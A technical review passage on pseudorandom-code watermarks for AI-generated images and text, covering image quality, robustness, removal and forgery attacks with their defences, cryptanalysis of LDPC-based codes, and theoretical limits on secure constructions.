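Gunn and colleagues tested their scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using images of 512×512 pixels and latents of 16,384 numbers. Most tests used checks of three positions. The table compares the scheme with the two earlier ones. FID measures the distance between two collections of images, so lower is better. Variety is the average perceptual difference between images made from the same prompt.

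| Watermark | FID, COCO captions | FID, Stable Diffusion prompts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.40 | 63.46 | 0.757 |
| PRC | 76.60 | 63.74 | 0.759 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.34 | 68.72 | 0.741 |
| Gaussian Shading | 77.93 | 69.93 | 0.650 |

The PRC watermark's FID scores are within one standard error of the unwatermarked ones. The creators of Gaussian Shading had reported no loss of FID, but according to Gunn and colleagues their code appears to draw a new key for every image, which hides the repetition. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, later repeated the quality test for the PRC watermark with about 5,000 captions and ten random seeds. They measured an FID of 25.66 with the watermark and 25.69 without it. (FID depends on the number of images, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

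Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network, ResNet18, to distinguish watermarked images from unwatermarked ones, using 7,500 of each. With the PRC watermark, the network memorised the training images, but its accuracy on new ones stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. It learned to recognise every other watermark they tested, even when each image's key was chosen at random from a set of ten.

The robustness tests used a 1% false positive rate and ten kinds of attack, including blur, noise, compression and regeneration by another model. Of the ordinary edits singled out in the results, JPEG compression at quality 20 was the most damaging. It reduced detection from 100% to 94% and left the images visibly blurred. Recovery of the 512-bit message was almost as robust as detection. When each check covered four positions, the watermark carried about 2,500 bits in unaltered images.

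Gunn and colleagues concede that their PRC watermark does worst against an attacker who knows the model's image encoder, the component that turns pixels into latents, and alters an image to mislead it. At one mild setting, detection stayed above 95%, though close inspection showed damage to the images. Stronger versions of the attack reduced detection further, and the PRC watermark then held up less well than StegaStamp, an older scheme that alters finished images. However, StegaStamp reduced image quality more than any other scheme of its type. The paper's summary plot of the strongest attacks omits this one. Gunn and colleagues suggest keeping the encoder private or training it to resist such changes, but Stable Diffusion's encoder is already public.

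### Ordinary processing and geometric changes

Wang and colleagues repeated several robustness tests at a false positive rate of one in a million. They counted an image as watermarked only if they could decode a 32-bit message from it, which is harder than detecting the watermark. The table shows the percentage of images that passed, first for COCO captions and then for Stable Diffusion prompts.

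| Change to the image | PRC | Gaussian Shading++ |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 96.9 / 94.0 | 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Blur | 91.0 / 84.1 | 99.4 / 98.0 |
| Median filter | 88.3 / 86.2 | 97.4 / 96.2 |
| Halving the size and restoring it | 99.4 / 99.0 | 99.7 / 99.9 |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 90.9 / 87.6 | 97.9 / 95.0 |

Neither set of tests included rotating, cropping or shifting the images. These changes could be a serious problem because each bit of the codeword has a fixed place in the latent. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has one latent cell for every eight pixels in each direction, so even a small shift can make the parity checks use the wrong bits.

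Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, analyse this weakness for latent-based schemes in general, including the PRC watermark. They prove that inversion does not cancel out rotation, scaling or translation, even after mathematical transforms that normally remove the effect of such changes. They also bound how far an edit can move the recovered watermark. The bound multiplies the amplification in generation by the amplification in inversion, both of which exceed one. A model that amplified less would tolerate more editing but produce less varied images.

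Inversion error limits robustness even without an attacker. To lower the false positive rate, the detector must require the recovered watermark to be closer to the original. If the permitted distance is smaller than the usual inversion error, the detector misses the watermark even in unaltered images. An error-correcting code does not need to recover the latent exactly, however. The theory guarantees detection only up to a certain amount of damage, but the watermark may still be detectable after an edit that exceeds this limit.

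### Removal by an attacker without the key

Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, showed that undetectability does not prevent removal. An attacker who cannot tell which latents carry a watermark can still know that the codeword is encoded in the signs of the latent's values, which reveals where the detector's decision changes. An attacker who also knows the latent exactly can use this to flip 5% of the bits with about a fifteenth of the distortion that random noise would need.

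The attack's advantage over random noise was smaller on real images. The attacker had Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not the prompt, the key or the detector. In a test on 100 PRC-watermarked images, a moderate change removed the watermark from 31% of them, compared with 3% for random noise of the same size. A change 50% larger removed it from 43%, compared with 14% for noise. These rates may overstate the threat to the original scheme, because Lee and colleagues required successful decoding of a message and used a less exact inversion than Gunn and colleagues did.

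Another removal attack, published in 2025, optimises changes to the image using a surrogate diffusion model that the attacker runs. *PGID* (Duong, Lei and Lau, 2026) found that the attack reduced detection of the PRC watermark to 0%, whether the surrogate was Stable Diffusion 2.1 or 1.5. Its defence improves the inversion. Before estimating the latent, the detector repeatedly runs a few steps of the diffusion process backwards and then a larger number forwards, which removes much of the attacker's perturbation. This restored detection of the PRC watermark to 97–100%. The attack also reduced detection of Gaussian Shading to 0–1% and of Tree-Ring to 10–25%, and the defence restored both to at least 99%.

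An operator would run this second test on suspicious images that fail the first. The extra processing does not use the key, so the false-positive theorem also applies to its output, and running both tests at most doubles the false-positive bound.

### Attackers who can query the detector

Lee and colleagues proposed a different defence, which multiplies every latent by a secret rotation matrix before generation and reverses the rotation at detection, so the attacker no longer knows where the detector's decision changes. They prove that, for a pseudorandom code with a suitable detector, no efficient attacker who only collects watermarked images can do better than adding random noise. The rotation adds 1.1 seconds per image (8.5%) and about a gigabyte of memory.

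The proof does not cover attackers who can use the detector, and public detection services are becoming more common. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker can reconstruct the rotation by submitting one large batch of queries, and needs to do this only once per key. For a latent of 16,384 numbers, they used about 268 million queries and 23 hours on five GPUs. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with less than 0.01 for random guesses.

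The calculation assumes that each query gives a latent directly to the detector. A public service would have to invert an image for each query, which took 19 seconds in Wang and colleagues' tests. At that speed, answering all the queries would take about 160 years of GPU time, so the attack is a more immediate concern for a leaked or copied detector than for a rate-limited service.

Lee and Chang's replacement applies a fresh rotation to half of each latent. A pseudorandom codeword in the other half identifies that rotation so the detector can reverse it, and a permanent secret rotation hides both halves. They prove that an attacker limited to one batch of queries can do no better than random noise $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, detection was 99% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 93% at quality 50. The proof does not cover attackers who choose each query based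 on earlier answers. Lee and Chang expect that such an attacker could recover the permanent rotation with enough queries, and they suggest rate limits to make this harder in practice.

### Forgery

A forger wants the detector to find a watermark in an image that the model never produced, perhaps to blame the model's operator for offensive content or to discredit a real photograph. The 2024 experiments tested only forgeries guided by a trained classifier, and these failed because no classifier could learn to recognise the PRC watermark. However, a forger can work without a classifier, using a single watermarked image and a surrogate model to transfer the image's latent to new content ("reprompting") or to an existing photograph ("imprinting"). The false-positive theorem does not cover these forgeries, because an image forged from a watermarked one is not independent of the key.

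Wang and colleagues measured how often such forgeries pass as genuine. The table gives their results for the PRC watermark when the forger has the owner's model, first for COCO captions and then for Stable Diffusion prompts. Tripwire-WM is their own design.

| Defence | Reprompted images accepted (%) | Imprinted images accepted (%) | Genuine images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 / 92.2 | 99.0 / 100 | 100 / 99.7 |
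| SemBind | 16.9 / 38.2 | 17.0 / 9.0 | 100 / 99.5 |
| PGID | 55.0 / 45.3 | 81.0 / 76.0 | 93.8 / 92.8 |
| Tripwire-WM | 1.4 / 13.4 | 0 / 0 | 99.6 / 99.6 |

Even with only Stable Diffusion 1.5, a forger succeeded against the undefended PRC watermark in 69–75% of reprompting attempts and at least 98% of imprinting attempts. Gaussian Shading++ was no safer without a defence. When the forger had the owner's model, the detector accepted 95–97% of reprompted images and all imprinted ones.

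Gunn and colleagues suggested that the digital signatures from Christ and Gunn's attribution scheme would provably prevent forgery. In text, a signature can sign the words themselves. An image's latent must exist before the image, so a signature in the latent cannot simply sign the finished image. A signature on another message survives when a forger transfers the whole latent to a different image.

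SemBind deals with this by tying the signs to the meaning of the image. It cannot distinguish a forgery it rejects from an unwatermarked image, so the operator does not learn of the attempt. PGID can report forgeries by checking whether the watermark disappears after extra processing, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it also flagged about 83% of genuine PRC images as forgeries after they were blurred.

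Tripwire-WM stores information about the image in the magnitudes of the latent, which the PRC watermark leaves random. The model first generates a draft image, and a secret neural network reduces its content to a 128-bit summary. The generator encrypts the summary, adds error correction and writes the result into the magnitudes. For each bit, it either keeps a magnitude or replaces it with the value at the opposite percentile of the distribution, such as the 90th for the 10th. This leaves the distribution of latents unchanged, so the watermark remains as undetectable as the underlying code. The model then generates the final image from the same signs and the new magnitudes.

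A forged image carries the source image's summary but shows different content, so the detector can report the mismatch. In tests with the PRC watermark, where the forger used the owner's model as the surrogate, the detector flagged every imprinted image. It also flagged 94% of reprompted images for COCO captions and 78% for Stable Diffusion prompts. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of genuine images, even after blurring, compression or regeneration.

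Generating each image twice increases the time from 3 to 6 seconds. The defence also assumes that forgers cannot query the detector and do not know the secret network. A forger who obtained the network could get 83% of reprompted images accepted with small further changes, although an additional check stopped that attack. The summary can distinguish a dog from a cat but is too coarse to distinguish one dog from another, so a forgery that keeps the scene and changes only the individual still passes.

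## Can someone without the key find the hidden pattern?

A security proof for a pseudorandom code shows that, as codewords get longer, the work of detecting the watermark without the key grows faster than any polynomial, while the work of detecting it with the key stays polynomial. The proof doesn't establish how much work an attack takes at a particular length, such as the 16,384 bits that the image watermark uses. For a code of fixed length, cryptographers count the operations in the best known attack and express the result in bits of security, where $k$ bits means about $2^k$ operations. A common target is 128 bits.

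### Searching for a single check

The most direct attack is an exhaustive search for one of the secret checks, using a collection of watermarked images. Gunn and colleagues estimate that this takes about $n^{t-1}$ steps, if a query to the image model counts as one step. There are roughly $n^t$ sets of $t$ positions, but the key contains almost $n$ checks and the attacker needs only one of them. With $n = 2^{14}$, the costs are

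$$t = 3:\ (2^{14})^2 = 2^{28}, \qquad t = 7:\ (2^{14})^6 = 2^{84}.$$

At a billion steps a second, the first search takes about a quarter of a second and the second about 600 million years. These times are rough. The step counts include each set once for every order of its positions, and removing the repeats lowers them to about $2^{25}$ and $2^{72}$, but testing one set against many images takes more than one step. Recovering the whole key takes longer than finding one check, but Christ and colleagues estimate $n^3$ steps for $t = 3$, or $2^{42}$, which is still feasible.

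Gunn and colleagues chose $t = 3$ for most experiments because short checks survive more damage. For cryptographic undetectability they recommend $t = 7$, which is half of $\log_2 n$, and report that the detector still works on unaltered images at that setting. They warn against using the scheme in its current form where secrecy is critical, as in steganography. They did not try to optimise the search, so a faster one may exist.

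Their failure to train a neural network to recognise the watermark doesn't show that someone without the key can't find the pattern, because a pattern can be hard to learn from examples and still be easy to find by search.

If $t$ grows in proportion to $\log n$, as the security proof requires, the search takes quasi-polynomial time. With $t = \log_2 n$, it takes about $n^{\log_2 n} = 2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ steps. That is $2^{196}$ steps for $n = 2^{14}$ and $2^{225}$ for $n = 2^{15}$, so this doubling of the code's length multiplies the attacker's work by $2^{29}$. By comparison, doubling the length would multiply the work by only eight if the best attack took $n^3$ steps, and would square it if the best attack took $2^n$ steps.

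Christ and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond parity checks. Suppose each binary codeword contains a random string and one further bit computed from it, and the relation between them tends to survive noise. That bit must then be correlated with the parity of some group of $O(\log n)$ bits of the string. An attacker can search all such groups in quasi-polynomial time. The result covers both the LDPC code and Golowich and Moitra's construction.

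### Attacks that use the encoding key

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, was the first study to attack these codes at realistic sizes. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the designers of Tripwire-WM) assume that the attacker knows the public encoding key, which consists of the generator matrix $G$ and the one-time pad. They chose this setting because a public encoding key would let any company embed watermarks that only a regulator could detect.

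The assumption that an attacker holds the encoding key fits Christ and Gunn's code, whose security theorem covers such attackers. It does not match Gunn and colleagues' published image scheme, where the key generator puts $G$, the pad and the parity checks into a single secret key and the operator releases none of it.

Each of the three attacks has a different target:

- The first breaks undetectability by recovering some of the secret checks from $G$. Each check corresponds to $t$ rows of $G$ that sum to zero. Such a set splits into two halves with equal sums, and there are far fewer half-sized sets than full ones.
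- The second also breaks undetectability, but through a flaw in the key generators of the text and image schemes. These build most rows of $G$ by adding $t-1$ other rows. When $t$ is small, there are so few combinations that some rows come out identical, and the corresponding two positions are then linked in every codeword. Wang and colleagues call such a key weak.
- The third breaks robustness. It separates the encoder's deliberate noise from the rest of the codeword, so that an editor can avoid changes that would accidentally undo existing errors.

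The table shows how much computation detection takes for the image scheme with $n = 2^{14}$. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' calculated probability that a newly generated key is weak.

| Sparsity $t$ | Search without any key | First attack, with encoding key | Chance of a weak key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2^{28}$ | $2^{21.9}$ | 99% |
| 4 | $2^{42}$ | $2^{27.9}$ | 0.4% |
| 5 | $2^{56}$ | $2^{33.8}$ | 1 in 107,000 |
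| 6 | $2^{70}$ | $2^{39.5}$ | 1 in 31 million |
| 7 | $2^{84}$ | $2^{45.1}$ | 1 in 6.5 billion |

In the easiest case, detection takes about $2^{22}$ operations, or four million. Even at the recommended $t = 7$, the image scheme has less than 46 bits of security against someone with the encoding key. At a billion operations a second, that attack would take about eleven hours.

Wang and colleagues tested both detection attacks with 128 keys per setting and 16 outputs per key. For images at $t = 3$, every key was weak. The first attack recovered an average of about six of a key's nearly 16,000 checks, which was enough to detect the watermark in 93% of cases. The second attack detected it in 96%. Neither raised a false alarm on ordinary images. At $t = 4$, the first attack found at least one check for 79% of the keys and then detected the watermark in 66% of cases, with 4% false alarms. Only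 2.3% of the keys were weak, but that is several times the calculated rate.

The attacker does not need the operator's exact image model. In another test at $t = 3$, with a lower detection threshold, the attacker inverted the images with parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 2.1. The first attack detected 61% of watermarks, and the second detected 95%.

### Which results need the encoding key?

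All three attacks, as Wang and colleagues ran them, start from the encoding key, so an operator who keeps the whole key secret blocks them in that form. This secrecy helps a lot at $t = 7$, because an outsider must then use the $n^{t-1}$ search, but it helps little at $t = 3$, where that search also takes little computation.

Keeping a weak key secret does not fully hide it either. Two linked positions form a parity check of sparsity two, and an attacker has only 134 million pairs of positions to check in a codeword of 16,384 bits. For larger $t$, weak keys mainly endanger systems with many keys, since the attacker needs only one of them to be weak. An operator with a single key at $t = 7$ faces little risk from them.

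The third attack depends on the encoding key at every sparsity. Against the text scheme it takes about $2^{73}$ operations, and Wang and colleagues calculate that no choice of $t$ raises this above $2^{75}$ for codes of up to $2^{17}$ bits. Against the image scheme it takes fewer than $2^{60}$, because the encoder adds only 1.8% noise at $t = 3$ and 0.8% at $t = 7$. LPN relies on noise to hide the random vector behind each codeword. At $t = 3$ that vector has 39 bits, and 39 randomly chosen positions are all free of noise about half the time.

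Low noise also limits how much an attacker gains from knowing where the existing errors are. If an attacker flips 30% of the bits in a codeword with 1.8% noise, avoiding those errors rather than choosing bits at random raises the total error rate only from 30.7% to 31.8%. In a test on images, Wang and colleagues removed most of the watermarks, although their released code appears to assume the result of the computationally demanding noise-recovery step.

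These attacks do not refute the LPN or planted XOR assumptions. They exploit short codes, small $t$, low noise and a faulty key generator, and the asymptotic theorems do not guarantee security for any particular choice of these.

### A trial on real text

Wang and colleagues also built what they believe is the first working version of Christ and Gunn's text watermark. They used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and generated responses of 1,024 tokens. The vocabulary had 152,064 tokens, so each token took 18 bits to encode, and one codeword of 18,432 bits filled a whole response.

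They varied the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely when raised. The detector found no watermarks at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4 it found them in 60% of responses, but the text was badly degraded and often mixed languages. At 1.6 and 1.8 it found them in more responses, but the text was almost unreadable. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on text generated at 1.8, so their results show that the attacks work on codewords embedded in text, but don't show whether they work on usable prose.

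The failure at normal temperatures matches the theory's prediction for text with little entropy. However, the trial used the original decoder, whose strict threshold amounts to 23 standard errors for a code with 17,510 checks. At $t = 3$, this decoder fails once about 22% of the bits are wrong. With a threshold of five standard errors, it would tolerate about 33%.

A better threshold might therefore allow detection in some of the texts at intermediate temperatures, but probably not in ordinary prose. If one of a token's 18 bits is completely unpredictable and the other 17 are certain, about 47% of the bits disagree with the codeword. The excess is then less than 0.01 percentage points, far below the standard error of 0.38.

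The trial is strong evidence against this design at this length. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem with a second model, Qwen-3B. But they did not test Christ and Gunn's suggestion of using only the first bit of each token, or the later constructions for low-entropy text, so their results for one implementation do not rule out all text watermarks of this kind.

### Repairs, and how long a secure code must be

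The weak keys are the easiest problem to fix. Wang and colleagues' new key generator first draws the checks at random from all positions, then derives $G$ from them, which makes identical rows very unlikely. Generating a key takes about $n^3$ steps instead of $n^2$, but the operator generates each key only once.

Their other repairs have drawbacks. More encoder noise would protect the random vector, but the watermark would tolerate less damage to the image. They also advise against recovering messages by belief propagation, which works only if $t$ stays constant as the code grows. Without it, the operator would need another way to carry a message, such as Christ and Gunn's use of many codewords.

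Longer codes with larger checks would make the first attack harder. Wang and colleagues calculate that about 128 bits of security against it requires a code of $2^{20}$ bits when $t = 15$ and $2^{32}$ bits when $t = 9$. The third attack takes at most $2^{122}$ operations at $n = 2^{24}$, whatever the value of $t$, so 128-bit security against it requires a code longer than $2^{24}$ bits.

At 18 bits per token, $2^{24}$ bits is about 930,000 tokens. The longest output that Wang and colleagues cite is 32,768 tokens, for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. A newer model with four times that limit would still reach only about a seventh of the required length. Even a model with a high enough limit would rarely write that much, and a shorter response would not contain a complete codeword. Image latents are also far too short. The largest that Wang and colleagues cite has 65,536 numbers, or $2^{16}$.

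The $2^{24}$ figure assumes that the attacker has the encoding key and that the number of columns in $G$ is set to the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible checks. More columns would make the third attack harder without lengthening the code, but the code's security would then depend on planted XOR. Wang and colleagues leave the best number of columns as an open question.

### Why not use standard cryptography?

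Garg and colleagues ruled out black-box constructions of the code, at a constant error rate, from general tools that cryptographers already trust, such as hash functions or public-key encryption. Their proof does not rely on any unproven assumption.

The proof starts from a code whose encoder and decoder can both query a random oracle, and removes the decoder's queries. Some queries are common, meaning the decoder makes them on a noticeable fraction of all possible strings. There can be only a few of these, so their answers fit into the secret key. For a rare query, the decoder uses a random answer instead. This causes an error only if the encoder made the same query and relied on the true answer.

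Noise makes that coincidence very unlikely. It moves the codeword to a random nearby string, and in a high-dimensional space the nearby strings lead to many different rare queries, so the encoder cannot predict which one the decoder will make. Removing all the queries leaves a code that would have to look random even to an adversary with unlimited computing power. No such code exists, because a short key cannot make an unlimited number of codewords look random to that adversary.

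The barrier does not apply to large alphabets. In *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*, Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025) showed that codes with large alphabets can tolerate high error rates using only one-way functions, the most basic tool in cryptography. For binary alphabets, they proved a barrier similar to that of Garg and colleagues. Binary codes, which suit both the signs of an image's latent and text with little entropy, therefore need an assumption about codes, noise or hidden structure.

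### Other assumptions

*New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (Ghentiyala and Guruswami, 2024) offers three alternatives. The first is a public-key code that tolerates any constant error rate below one half. It assumes that an attacker can barely tell a random hypergraph (a network whose links each join five points) from one with a small planted structure, and that Goldreich's generator, which computes each output bit from five input bits, produces bits that look random. The guarantee is weaker than usual because an attacker's advantage over guessing must shrink towards zero but may do so slowly. A quasi-polynomial search can find the planted structure, since its size is proportional to $\log n$.

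Their second alternative keeps the LDPC code but relaxes planted XOR. The chosen rows of the matrix may now sum to a vector with a few random 1s, so the hidden relation doesn't have to hold exactly. This should make the relation harder to notice, although Ghentiyala and Guruswami have only minor evidence that the new assumption is weaker. But the alternative requires LPN to remain hard at noise rates that shrink towards zero as the code grows.

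The third alternative needs no unproven assumption, but it is secure only against attackers whose memory is limited to slightly less than $n^{1.5}$ bits. For $n = 16{,}384$, ignoring constants, that is about 260 kilobytes. Ghentiyala and Guruswami consider this code unlikely to be practical for watermarking, because most generative models use more memory than that.

The permuted code of Christ and colleagues, published in December 2025 and accepted at STOC 2026, is the first with a plausible claim to subexponential security. Under that claim, even an attacker running for time $2^{n^c}$, for some constant $c > 0$, would be unable to tell codewords from random strings. The code avoids the quasi-polynomial attack because it has no short parity checks. Every relation among the symbols of the underlying code involves at least a fixed power of $n$ positions. The decoder undoes the secret shuffling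 and relabelling, then uses the whole codeword at once.

The claim depends on the permuted codes conjecture. Christ and colleagues give two main kinds of evidence for it. They prove that it follows from the permuted puzzles conjecture, which other cryptographers had introduced for private database searches. They also prove that, for alphabets of constant size, a number of codewords proportional to $\log n$ is statistically almost identical to random strings. This second result does not cover the large-alphabet Reed–Solomon code from which they build the edit-resistant watermark, although the watermark itself is binary.

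However, cryptographers broke an early version of the permuted puzzles conjecture that left out the noise. Christ and colleagues found no counterexample to their own conjecture, but they state it broadly to invite attacks. The asymptotic advantage may also matter little at practical sizes. Their example uses a Reed–Solomon code of dimension $n^{1/5}$, which is about 7 for $n = 16{,}384$, so the shortest relations would involve only about eight symbols. They note that other powers of $n$ would also work, but a real system would need concrete parameters and its own cryptanalysis.

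All these alternatives remain theoretical. Wang and colleagues describe the LDPC code as the only feasible pseudorandom code to date, and Gunn and colleagues did not try the alternatives available in 2024 on images. If someone finds a better binary code that handles substitution errors, Huang and colleagues' edit-resistant construction could use it without any further assumption. Christ and colleagues leave open whether subexponential security is possible under a more standard assumption, such as LPN itself.
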